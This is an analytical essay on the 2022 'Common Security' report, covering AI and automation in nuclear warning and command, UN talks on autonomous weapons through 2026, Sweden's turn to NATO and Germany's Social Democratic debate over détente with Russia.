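A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites detect the heat of its engines soon after launch, and radars pick up the warheads later. Officers then have to rule out a fault in the warning system and contact the head of government. A leader who wants to fire before the warheads land has perhaps ten minutes to decide.

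A false alarm does no harm if somebody discovers the error before a leader has to decide whether to retaliate. In November 1979 a training tape at the American air defence headquarters produced what looked like a massive Soviet attack, and officers took about six minutes to establish that it was not real. A president with only five minutes to decide would have had to choose between retaliating against an attack that had not happened and risking the loss of the missiles on the ground.

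Automation can shorten the time available for decisions. If one side's machines can plan and launch an attack faster, the other side gets less warning and may automate its own response to keep up, which gives the first side a reason to go faster still. This is the security dilemma again, but the two sides compete on speed instead of missiles. Deen (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making*, uses the phrase "machine speed" for the resulting decision-making.

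Automation can also make errors harder to find. An officer may be unable to see why a complex program reached its verdict, and people tend to trust a system that is usually right. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for engine flares. A program that passed on any warning above a set level of confidence would have passed on this one. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information office for western Europe, describes the same worry that people will be less able to step in before an escalation gets out of control.

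Conventional weapons have already caused accidents of this kind. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Common Security 2022 overlooks the reasonable objection that a faster computer could also separate real attacks from false ones sooner, giving a leader more time to think. UNRIC likewise cites work by the UN's disarmament research institute on how AI might help commanders weigh the risk to civilians. A government may gain time by using a program to check warnings, but it loses time if a program chooses the response. Palme's commission had already proposed a helpful use of automation, in which devices at missile bases would tell the other side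 about a launch, but none of the 2022 recommendations would use technology to reassure a rival.

Recommendation 4.4 comes closest to the original idea of common security. A government that loses its warning satellites in a crisis may assume that an attack is coming. Because a Russian mistake could kill Americans, they are safer when Russia's satellites work well, and Russians have the same interest in American satellites. This shared interest is common security in its 1982 sense, and it requires no trust. *Common Security 2022* could have made much more of it.

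### Shared command systems and hypersonic missiles

The two measures in Recommendation 4.1 depend on each other. Armed forces often run nuclear and conventional operations through the same satellites, radio links and headquarters. Suppose that China, in a war over Taiwan, disables an American satellite to stop it from tracking conventional missiles. If the satellite also warns of nuclear attack, officials in Washington lose part of their nuclear warning and cannot tell whether China is trying to win a conventional battle or preparing a nuclear strike. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the US government said it might consider a nuclear response even to a non-nuclear attack on its warning and command systems.

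Cyber attacks are even harder to interpret. Spies and saboteurs may break into a network by the same route, so a defender who finds an intruder cannot be sure whether it means to read the network or disable it. A ban on attacking networks that carry nuclear orders would not be enough on its own, because a state could break it by accident when attacking a conventional network that also carried those orders. Separating the two networks would at least let states obey the ban. Tong Zhao, a member of the 2022 advisory commission, co-wrote a 2017 study of these risks from a Chinese perspective.

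Separation has drawbacks that Common Security 2022 does not discuss. A second set of satellites is expensive. A government may also find the overlap useful, since a rival who fears hitting nuclear command by accident will hesitate to attack conventional command. Separation would make the conventional network safer to attack. A supporter of deterrence might therefore keep the systems together and accept some risk of a misunderstanding.

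Common Security 2022 argues less convincingly about hypersonic missiles. Ordinary long-range missiles already reach hypersonic speeds. The new ones fly lower and can turn, so ground radars detect them later and their target stays uncertain for longer, which is a good reason to limit them. The report goes on to conclude that nuclear deterrence "has become unreliable even for those who believed in it". But deterrence depends on the attacker expecting retaliation, and missiles that can evade defences make retaliation more certain. Russia justified its hypersonic Avangard on these grounds, after the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Palme's commission had defended that treaty because it kept both sides vulnerable.

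### What the report leaves out

*Common Security 2022* treats AI as a component of weapons. It does not discuss general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, or the possibility that people could lose control of it.

*Common Security 2022* could have included a paragraph on civilian AI without any special foresight. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, which could write, translate and produce simple computer code, in 2020. In September 2021 the British government said in its national AI strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of general AI that does not share human aims. That same month the UN Secretary-General called for regulation of AI in *Our Common Agenda*, which the drafters cite repeatedly. Nobody could expect much more in April 2022, when few diplomats were talking about language models and ChatGPT's release was seven months away.

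The absence of the companies that build AI is harder to excuse, particularly in a report that a trade union confederation helped to publish. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company decided not to renew it. The workers were refusing to build military technology, which is close to what the drafters hoped for in the arms industry. Common Security 2022 discusses business only in general terms, recommending that companies respect human rights and that governments make them check their supply chains.

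Common Security 2022 calls for "accountability, verification, and transparency" at the heart of a new approach to security, but it attaches no method of verification to any of the six recommendations. This omission is a serious obstacle to controlling autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that a person steers and one that picks its own targets may lie entirely in the software, which the owner can change after an inspection.

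Altmann, one of the project's own speakers, had worked on this problem. In 2013 he and the American physicist Mark Gubrud proposed that states keep a secure record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with a treaty organisation. If an attack looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. The method would not reveal an unused autonomous mode, but the drafters could still have briefly recommended it as a first step.

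Common Security 2022 also leaves "autonomous weapons systems" undefined. Since about 1980, navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and a plain ban would cover these too. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed banning only autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. Governments that depend on automatic defences could accept that proposal more easily than recommendation 4.2.

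### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. They last banned a new type of weapon in 1995, when they prohibited blinding lasers before they were widely used. That precedent is encouraging, but the major powers had invested much less in blinding lasers than they now have in military AI.

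The project's webinar took place in the middle of the convention's review conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021 according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The conference had little to work with because its expert group had failed to agree on a substantive report that year. SIPRI attributes much of the failure to Russia and a few others, India and Cuba in particular, which opposed most of the draft. The Belgian chair could only issue the text as a summary on his own responsibility. The Common Security 2022 report recommended a ban a few months later without mentioning the forum or the Russian opposition.

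Supporters of new rules also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution but cannot make it binding. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare 2024) reports that in December 2024 the Assembly called for informal talks in New York the next year. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Support remained broad in the autumn of 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty.

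A decision was due by the end of 2026, which SIPRI (2025) had called a critical juncture because the expert group's mandate would expire and the convention's next review conference would meet. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin that year, but the United States had moved closer to Russia's position. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in September that the two countries' resistance had put an agreement in doubt. On 16 November, the opening day of the conference, The Straits Times (2026) reported that both were expected to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons.

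Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots) suggests that many other states had joined them by the middle of the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks changes in the wording.

| Stage of the conference | Proposed task |
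|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
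| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The last version prevailed. The conference closed just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Countries now have until 2028 to work out rules that could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) she also conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said more bluntly that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

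Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and some of the account rests on corridor talk, such as the claim that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Russia is more clearly responsible for the final text, since its delegates resisted the word "negotiate" longest, though American diplomats had helped to weaken earlier drafts.

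China's position is harder to classify. Since 2018 it has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed defining unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban on these weapons and give up very little.

The United States and Russia were on the same side, which is awkward for common security. Each apparently values its freedom to build autonomous weapons more than a shared limit that would protect it from the other's. The war in Ukraine strengthens this preference because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Soldiers who lose drones to jamming every day will want drones that can find the target by themselves.

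Palme's argument depended on a danger that could destroy both superpowers. Autonomous drones kill soldiers and civilians, but so far they do not threaten the survival of the American or Russian state. Leaders in Washington and Moscow could not rationally believe they would gain from nuclear war, but they can still believe they will gain from an arms race in these drones.

### Space, cyber attacks and hypersonic missiles since 2022

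One part of the report's agenda advanced three days before its launch, when the United States promised on 18 April 2022 to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. A Russian test the previous November had scattered more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China among the nine. The promise covers only tests, so it would not stop a state from jamming or destroying an early-warning satellite in a war, which recommendation 4.4 aimed to prevent.

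Governments have not strengthened the Outer Space Treaty. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. On cyber attacks, a UN working group agreed in July 2025 to create a permanent forum, but governments have not adopted a specific ban on attacking nuclear command.

New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was the only limit on hypersonic missiles until it expired in February 2026. It covered the Avangard, a hypersonic missile that Russia showed to American inspectors in November 2019. Common Security 2022 could have used this as a working example of how to verify a limit on a hypersonic weapon, but did not.

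### Human control of nuclear weapons

Recommendation 4.3, against automated nuclear command, has attracted the most agreement from nuclear powers. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The US government included the pledge in a wider declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out.

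The most important step came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to both governments, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Relations were poor at the time, and China had suspended arms control talks with the United States that July over American arms sales to Taiwan. Reaching an understanding despite this fitted the Palme commission's rule against linking arms control to other political disputes.

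The promise also required little of either government. Neither had announced a plan to let a machine order a nuclear attack, and neither gave up a weapon or accepted inspections. The wording covers the decision to attack but not the work that precedes it. A program could still detect the supposed launch, judge the enemy's intentions and rank the possible responses, and a president with a few minutes left might simply approve the first option.

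Recommendation 4.3 is broader because it covers all of command and control, but Common Security 2022 does not specify how much automation it would forbid. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act before any missile could be launched. The recommendation could be read as either banning or allowing Perimeter.

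In October 2025, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico brought the question to the UN General Assembly. Nuclear powers had once tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and Kiribati. The Assembly passed the six countries' resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command for as long as nuclear weapons exist.

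The United Nations adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it, and China abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, were not surprised that no nuclear-weapon state supported it. The UN's disarmament committee had approved the text earlier in the autumn by 115 votes to 8. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the committee also approved a more general resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, again over American and Russian opposition.

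The United States, Britain and France therefore voted against a demand that resembles their own 2022 declaration. They probably still oppose letting machines launch missiles and are willing to declare human control as their own policy, but they do not want countries without nuclear weapons to impose it on them, especially in a resolution that calls for abolishing those weapons.

Biden and Xi's statement in Lima got further with China than the resolution did, because Xi had to concede only to a rival who made the same concession. It was also more fragile, because Biden left office nine weeks later and Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, was not a party to it.

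## Sweden's turn to NATO in the weeks after the report

Palme's party still opposed Swedish membership of NATO when the Palme Center and its partners launched their report on 21 April 2022. The party reversed its position on 15 May. Two days later the foreign minister, Ann Linde, signed Sweden's application. She had spoken at one of the project's webinars the previous November. Hans Dahlgren, a former aide to the Palme Commission, was in the same cabinet as minister for EU affairs.

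In *Ett svenskt NATO-medlemskap i ett europeiskt sammanhang*, the legal scholar Cramér gives Russia's attack on Ukraine as the immediate motive for Sweden's turn to NATO. But the Social Democrats had not changed their minds about NATO when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

### How the Social Democrats changed course

In November 2021 the Social Democrats' congress confirmed that Sweden should stay outside military alliances, and the defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, promised delegates that he would never take part in a NATO application. On 8 March 2022, twelve days into the invasion, Prime Minister Magdalena Andersson still warned that an application could "destabilise" the region further. Moderaterna, the largest centre-right party, complained in *The Social Democrats do not have a veto right* (2022) that many Social Democrats were stuck in Cold War ideas about neutrality.

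Voters shifted towards NATO membership before the party did. A Demoskop poll for the newspaper Aftonbladet in January 2022 found 42 percent in favour and 37 percent against. In early March, Demoskop found 51 percent in favour and 27 percent against. By 20 April, the day before the launch of the Palme Center's report, the figures were 57 and 21 percent.

The University of Gothenburg's *Opinion on NATO* describes a longer series of surveys, in which researchers there have asked about membership every autumn since 1994. Opponents led for about twenty years, and then the two sides drew level. Opinion was still divided in the autumn of 2021, but it shifted by a record amount over the following year.

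*Sverige i Nato* (2024), published by Sweden's main peace society, Svenska Freds, links the change in attitudes partly to Social Democratic leaders beginning to waver. Demoskop's March figures suggest that the invasion mattered more, since a majority already favoured joining while Andersson was still arguing against it. Torkildsen and Persson's student thesis, *Från otänkbart till nödvändigt på 80 dagar* (2026), connects the party's turn to the polls. Andersson also faced an election in September and presumably did not want to spend the summer defending an unpopular position.

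Finland's move towards NATO added to the pressure on Sweden to join. Finland shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and by May a poll for the broadcaster Yle put Finnish support for membership at 76 percent. On 12 May the Finnish president and prime minister called for joining without delay (Ledel 2022, *Swedish security review paves way for NATO bid*). Swedish Social Democrats had long argued that Sweden should stay out of NATO partly for Finland's sake, so that Moscow would have no excuse to put more pressure on the Finns. That argument no longer applied once Finland wanted to join. Hagström (2022), in *Sveriges väg mot Nato, kantad av identitetspolitik och bristfällig analys*, concludes that the party's leaders had committed themselves early on to making the same choice as Finland.

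The party executive decided to back a NATO bid on 15 May, a few hours after Finland's official announcement. According to AFP's *Sweden's ruling Social Democratic Party backs NATO bid* (2022), some members worried that the leadership was rushing. The party's women's federation, which had helped stop Sweden's nuclear weapons programme decades earlier, opposed joining. To reassure such members, the executive promised to work for unilateral reservations against nuclear weapons and permanent bases in Sweden.

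The four centre-right parties had wanted membership for years, and the far-right Sweden Democrats also quickly came to support it (Mänsklig säkerhet, *Perspektiv på Nato och Sverige*, 2024). With the Social Democrats' support, there was an overwhelming majority in parliament for joining, according to Rolander's *Sweden’s ruling social Democrats support joining NATO* (2022).

### The case for joining

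The official reasoning is in the Swedish Government's *Deterioration of the security environment* (2022), a review by a working group from all eight parliamentary parties. The government appointed the group on 16 March, Linde led its six meetings, and the group published its findings on 13 May. The review made no formal recommendation, but its analysis clearly supported joining NATO.

Sweden already had plenty of military partners. The working group went through what each arrangement offered and where it stopped.

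| Partner | What Sweden had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Joint operational planning, exercises, use of each other's military facilities | A binding promise of help; even a formal two-country alliance could not replace NATO |
| European Union | A treaty duty on members to aid one that suffers an attack | Collective defence, which members had neither the will nor the forces to build |
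| United States | Exercises and cooperation on equipment | Any guarantee, since Washington gives none to European countries outside NATO |
| Britain | A political declaration of solidarity, signed on 11 May 2022 | A binding obligation |
| NATO, as a partner | Exercises, shared information, rules for hosting allied troops | A part in decisions, and protection under the alliance's treaty |

Nothing in the table obliged any country to fight for Sweden. This also limited joint planning for war. NATO countries could train with Swedish forces, but the alliance would not rely on a non-member for its own defence. Ukraine was a NATO partner too, and no member of the alliance had sent forces to defend it.

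The working group did not think Sweden could stay out of a war in northern Europe. NATO would expect Swedish help, and Russian planners already assumed that Sweden would give it. Sweden therefore faced many of the risks of NATO membership without its protection. For example, Russia might try to take the Baltic island of Gotland early in a conflict and expect to get away with it. If Finland joined without Sweden, Sweden would be the only Nordic or Baltic country outside the alliance, and more exposed as a result.

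Membership would bring Sweden under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. The working group expected this to raise the threshold for war across the region. Sweden would also join NATO's planning and command and contribute 600 to 700 million kronor a year to the common budget. It would have to accept the alliance's nuclear doctrine, although each member can refuse to host nuclear weapons. In the parliamentary debate of 16 May, recorded in Riksdagen's *Särskild debatt med anledning av rapporten från de säkerhetspolitiska överläggningarna* (2022), the opening speaker argued that Sweden needed formal guarantees because Russia might take similar risks close to Sweden.

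This is an argument for deterrence against the kind of danger that Palme's reasoning handles least well. A Russian government might expect to gain from a quick landing on Gotland, though not from a nuclear war. Article 5 is meant to make such a landing dangerous for Russia too.

The working group noted that Russia had never attacked a NATO member but had recently attacked countries outside the alliance. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because those countries, Georgia and Ukraine, were former Soviet republics, and Moscow had not invaded the non-members Sweden, Finland or Austria since NATO was founded. Hagström, a professor at the Swedish Defence University, says most Swedes assumed that Russia had attacked Ukraine because Ukraine had no allies, and hardly discussed whether its growing ties with NATO had contributed. He expects both explanations to prove too simple.

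Hagström also found two conflicting accounts of the alliance in the review. Supporters argued that membership would make Sweden safe because Article 5 guaranteed help. They also reassured people who feared being dragged into other countries' wars that each member decides for itself what help to give. Both accounts are partly true, but if Sweden can decide what help to give, so can the countries that might have to defend it.

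Hagström mainly criticises the review for ignoring the security dilemma. Supporters of membership compared it to home insurance, but buying insurance does not affect burglars, whereas joining an alliance may alarm a rival and lead it to arm. The Swedish Government did publish a section on Russia's views, which stated that NATO was no threat to Russia and then listed the ways in which Russia might retaliate, including cyber attacks, sabotage and violations of Swedish airspace. It did not discuss how Sweden might calm Russia's fears, whether or not they were justified.

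Russia has reacted in part as Hagström's argument predicts. In December 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would create a Leningrad military district and station units there because Finland had joined NATO. But it is doubtful that Moscow was very frightened. By May 2022 it had sent most of its ground forces to Ukraine and left its western border thinly defended, which a government expecting an attack from NATO would be unlikely to do.

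### The report's small part in the debate

The working group mentions neither Common Security 2022 nor Palme in its text. Apart from the name of an EU policy, it uses the phrase "common security" once, for what EU members build by cooperating with one another rather than with a rival. It would therefore be a mistake to read the NATO decision as a Swedish verdict on Common Security 2022.

Demoskop found 57 percent support for membership before the report was published, so those respondents cannot have been rejecting it. The report also contained little about NATO membership, the question Swedes were debating, though an opponent could have quoted its call to reassess existing alliances. In its dissent from the review, the Left Party called for nuclear-weapon-free zones in the Nordic region, the Baltic and the Arctic. That comes close to both Palme's commission and the 2022 report, but the party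 cited neither. Hagström likewise took the security dilemma from the political scientist John Herz. The report may have been noticed elsewhere in Sweden, but the review behind the decision shows no trace of it.

The report's publishers did not bring it into the debate over NATO membership. On 31 May, two weeks after Linde signed the NATO application, the Olof Palme International Center advertised its webinar with Margot Wallström. The announcement linked common security to Stockholm+50, a UN environmental conference about to open in Stockholm, and did not mention NATO.

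The Palme Center does not appear to have taken a public position on membership. It had an obvious reason for caution, since the Social Democratic Party, one of its founders, was divided on the question. Its apparent silence was still striking, because the Center, which is named after Palme, had just published a programme for European security, and joining NATO was the largest change in Swedish security policy for two centuries.

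### The quarrel over Palme's legacy

The review's working group wrote that staying out of military alliances had historically served Sweden well, which allowed the Social Democrats to drop the policy without disowning it. The group's Liberal and Christian Democrat members objected that Sweden had lived in a no-man's-land, because Russia counted it as part of the West but the West had promised it nothing.

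The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2022) published a sharper criticism that September. It argued that in the 1970s and 1980s Swedes came to regard neutrality as morally superior to joining an alliance, an idea especially associated with Palme. Yet for most of the Cold War, Sweden had secret arrangements with NATO countries to counter a Soviet attack.

The secret cooperation is well established, but Palme's role in it is less clear. A Swedish commission reported in 1994 that the country's governments had prepared between 1949 and 1969 to receive Western military help. Palme became prime minister only in October 1969, though he had been a minister since 1963. The defence analyst Robert Dalsjö later argued that the links withered in the following decades, while the journalist Mikael Holmström argued that they survived. Dalsjö's account implies that Palme meant what he said about neutrality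 and left Sweden less protected than before, whereas Holmström's implies that he was more prudent and less candid.

In either case the charge is against neutrality, not common security. A Swede could think Palme's neutrality a sham and still accept his argument about nuclear war. Vance, Owen and Bahr, who served on his commission, all came from NATO countries, and the commission never asked any country to leave an alliance.

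Rolf Ekéus, a veteran disarmament diplomat who had led the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, was among those who wanted to keep the old policy. On 10 May 2022 he warned in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that membership could become a historic tragedy for Sweden. Others objected mainly to the haste. The Left Party wanted a referendum, as Sweden had held on joining the EU and on the euro, and the Greens wanted to wait for the September election. Writing as chair of Swedish Pugwash, a scientists' group that works against nuclear weapons, Jonter (2024) says in *Nato och Sverige* that there seemed to be too little time for a broad democratic discussion.

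Opponents of membership also faced a good deal of abuse. In a study of the years 2014 to 2018, Hagström found that they attracted ten times as many negative Twitter posts as supporters did, and many of these posts called them Russian agents or useful idiots. He also found that 65 percent of 354 editorials and opinion pieces in the four biggest newspapers favoured membership. Hagström had been a target himself, which is a reason to treat his judgement of the climate in 2022 with some care, though journalists told him that spring that they struggled to find experts who opposed joining.

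The process was quick, as critics say, but their charge that politicians overrode the voters is weaker. Parties that supported membership won more than 85 percent of the vote in the September 2022 election, four months after Sweden applied and half a year before its parliament, the Riksdag, approved accession in March 2023. If Sweden had waited until September to decide, Finland would have had to go ahead alone or wait as well.

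Others thought that Sweden could join NATO and keep most of Palme's legacy. The European Council on Foreign Relations noted in *Adapting ally* that the Social Democratic leadership had promised to maintain its line on nuclear disarmament. In an essay in *NATO and Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), Jonter and Rosengren argue that Finland and Sweden can and should do more for disarmament as members. They too call the decision to join hasty, but they see it as continuing a path Sweden had followed since signing a cooperation agreement with NATO in 1994. *Sweden, Finland, and the Meaning of Alliance Membership* (2023) also supports the view that membership continued an existing path. It argues that both countries already cooperated with NATO far more closely than standard theories of alliances would predict, and that part of what a formal treaty added was a new identity.

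Jonter and Rosengren also show that Sweden's work for disarmament had faded long before. Maj-Britt Theorin, its disarmament representative, left her post in 1991 when a conservative government took over, and the Social Democrats did not appoint a successor when they returned to power in 1994. Later initiatives included a coalition of states for nuclear disarmament in 1998 and an international commission under Hans Blix in 2003. Sweden voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 but never joined it. The Left Party blames pressure from NATO for that, so the alliance may have limited Swedish policy even while Sweden was outside it.

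Norway is the best evidence that a NATO member can practise something like common security. It has refused to host foreign bases in peacetime since 1949 and later refused nuclear weapons, partly to reassure Moscow. Brodén, Jonter and Rosengren (2025), in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*, conclude that Norway and Denmark balanced disarmament work with their commitments to the alliance. In May 2022 Sweden's Social Democrats promised reservations that would have put the country in a similar position.

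### Sweden and the party since accession

The Social Democrats lost power in the September 2022 election, so they could not carry out that promise. The new government under Ulf Kristersson, the Moderate leader, made no formal reservations. Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry until 7 March 2024. In May 2024 Kristersson said that Sweden did not need nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime but that war would be a completely different situation. The following month the Riksdag approved an agreement that gives American forces access to 17 Swedish bases. Although the agreement contains no ban on nuclear weapons, the Social Democrats voted for it.

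The Greens had asked in 2022 that Sweden stay out of exercises with nuclear weapons and out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Sweden has since joined the group. In October 2026 it also sent Gripen fighters to Steadfast Noon, the alliance's annual nuclear exercise, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (2026). The Gripens do not carry nuclear weapons, but they help allies practise using them. Lind (2026), in *Sweden's Slippery Slope*, writes that Sweden has begun to embrace the logic of nuclear deterrence. She directs the Swedish branch of a physicians' movement against nuclear war and is not neutral, but the facts support her on this point. NATO membership did not require any of these steps, and Swedish governments chose not to follow Norway's example.

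One prediction from each side of the 2022 debate has held up fairly well. The Left Party warned that American politics was too unstable to rely on, and Ålander (2026) writes in *Towards a New NATO* that Sweden and Finland joined just as the link with the United States weakened under Donald Trump. She also finds that membership has strengthened cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries, as the working group expected.

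The Social Democrats show no sign of wanting to reopen the question. In June 2025 they joined all the other parties in parliament in a deal to borrow up to 300 billion kronor for defence. Under the proposal in the Palme Center's report, governments would have been cutting their military budgets by 2 percent a year at that time. Before the 2026 election, the World Socialist Web Site's *Right-wing consensus over militarism and austerity in Sweden's election campaign* (2026) attacked all the main parties, including Andersson's Social Democrats, for agreeing to prepare Sweden for war. The site is far to the left of these parties and hostile to all of them.

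Andersson campaigned on migration, climate, health care and jobs, according to Cole (2026), in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*. The Social Democrats came first on 13 September with 99 of the 349 seats but could not form a government. On 30 November Kristersson won a second term with 127 votes for him and 158 against, because only an absolute majority of 175 can block a candidate. All 99 Social Democrats voted against him, according to Riksdagen's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026).

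Relations with Russia would probably have changed little under Andersson. The plans she described to Politico after the election, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site iPress, did not include talks with Moscow. She wanted the EU to make foreign policy decisions more effectively, use frozen Russian assets for Ukraine, and build closer ties with Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia.

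## Germany's dispute over common security, 2022 to 2025

People in Germany argued over the concept of common security, whereas Sweden's politicians took their country into NATO almost without mentioning it. The concept's German defenders included the historian Peter Brandt, who had sat on the 2022 report's advisory commission, and Reiner Braun of the International Peace Bureau, one of the report's publishers. Most of the people they needed to convince belonged to the Social Democratic Party (SPD), which led the government when Russia invaded Ukraine and has been the junior coalition partner since May 2025.

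### The détente tradition

The SPD's attachment to common security goes back to July 1963, about two years after the Berlin Wall went up, when Egon Bahr, an aide to West Berlin's mayor Willy Brandt, spoke in the Bavarian town of Tutzing. Bahr argued that outside pressure only made communist governments tighten their control, but that they might allow their people more freedom if they felt safer. He called this "change through rapprochement". Many Christian Democrats replied that no understanding with Moscow was possible.

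Brandt became chancellor in 1969 and signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland the next year, agreeing that West Germany would respect Europe's post-war borders. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, badly wanted this commitment, and Brandt gave up only a claim to land that Germany had already lost. West Germany also stayed well armed. It belonged to NATO, conscripted young men and spent more than 3 percent of its GDP on defence in those years.

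The party later disagreed over how to balance the two. Brandt's successor, Helmut Schmidt, helped bring about NATO's 1979 decision to station new missiles in western Europe. In 1983, a year after Schmidt lost office, an SPD congress rejected the missiles. Social Democrats looking to the party's past for guidance on Russia can therefore find support for both arming and refusing to arm.

After the Cold War, trade became part of the tradition. *Die Zukunft der NATO* (Dembinski and Spanger, 2025), a study for the SPD-linked Friedrich Ebert Foundation, describes a conviction among most German decision-makers that economic ties, especially in energy, would help keep the peace with Russia. On 1 February 2022, three weeks before the invasion, Oliver Hermes, the chairman of German industry's committee on eastern Europe, was still calling for a "Helsinki 2.0". A second Helsinki process, the 2022 report's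 best-known proposal, was then an ordinary idea in German business circles.

Some Social Democrats already had doubts. In December 2021 Nils Schmid, a foreign policy specialist in the SPD's parliamentary group, said that détente had been possible only because West Germany was anchored in NATO, and that Russia kept breaking the rules no matter how often people met its officials. A month later the group's leader, Rolf Mützenich, asked Germans to also see the world from other people's point of view. He wanted to try every chance to negotiate and eventually to build a security system that included both blocs.

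### The policy change of February 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days into the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, spoke in parliament of a *Zeitenwende*, a turn of the era. He said Germany would set up a fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces, spend more than 2 percent of GDP on defence and buy less Russian energy. His government had agreed the day before to send weapons to Ukraine. *Osteuropa zwischen Mauerfall und Ukrainekrieg*, a book on eastern Europe since 1989, describes the invasion as the end of about fifty years in which Germany had seen itself as a mediator between the West and Moscow.

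Yet in the same speech Scholz repeated Bahr's formula that lasting security in Europe was not possible against Russia. Other leading Social Democrats soon dropped it. In October 2022 the party's co-leader, Lars Klingbeil, said that it no longer held and that the task now was to organise security *from* Russia. In December 2023 a party congress adopted the same position for as long as nothing fundamental changed in Moscow.

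The formula can mean that Russia is too large and too heavily armed to leave out of any lasting settlement, which few people in Germany deny. It can also mean that Germany should not organise its defence against the present Russian government, a view Klingbeil rejected. In much of the argument over the next three years, one side defended the first meaning while the other attacked the second.

### The appeal of April 2023

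Brandt's son Peter published an appeal to Scholz at the beginning of April 2023 with Braun, Reiner Hoffmann and Michael Müller. Hoffmann had led the German Trade Union Confederation until 2022. Müller, a former junior minister, chaired the Naturfreunde, an environmental association with roots in the labour movement. The appeal's title called for a ceasefire and common security "now".

They urged Scholz to work with France to enlist Brazil, China, India and Indonesia as mediators. A quick ceasefire, they argued, would stop the killing and open the way to talks, and eventually to a common security order in Europe. They called the war a Russian war of aggression and wrote that peace had to rest on international law but was possible only with Russia.

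Neue Entspannungspolitik (2023), a network that campaigns for a new détente policy, lists about 200 signatories. They include Brandt's former office manager and Bahr's former adviser on disarmament, a former president of parliament and four former leaders of the metalworkers' union IG Metall. Most of the well-known signatories had retired, although two serving members of IG Metall's executive board also signed. The list is better evidence of support for common security among people who had built their careers during détente than of support among the unions' present leaders or members.

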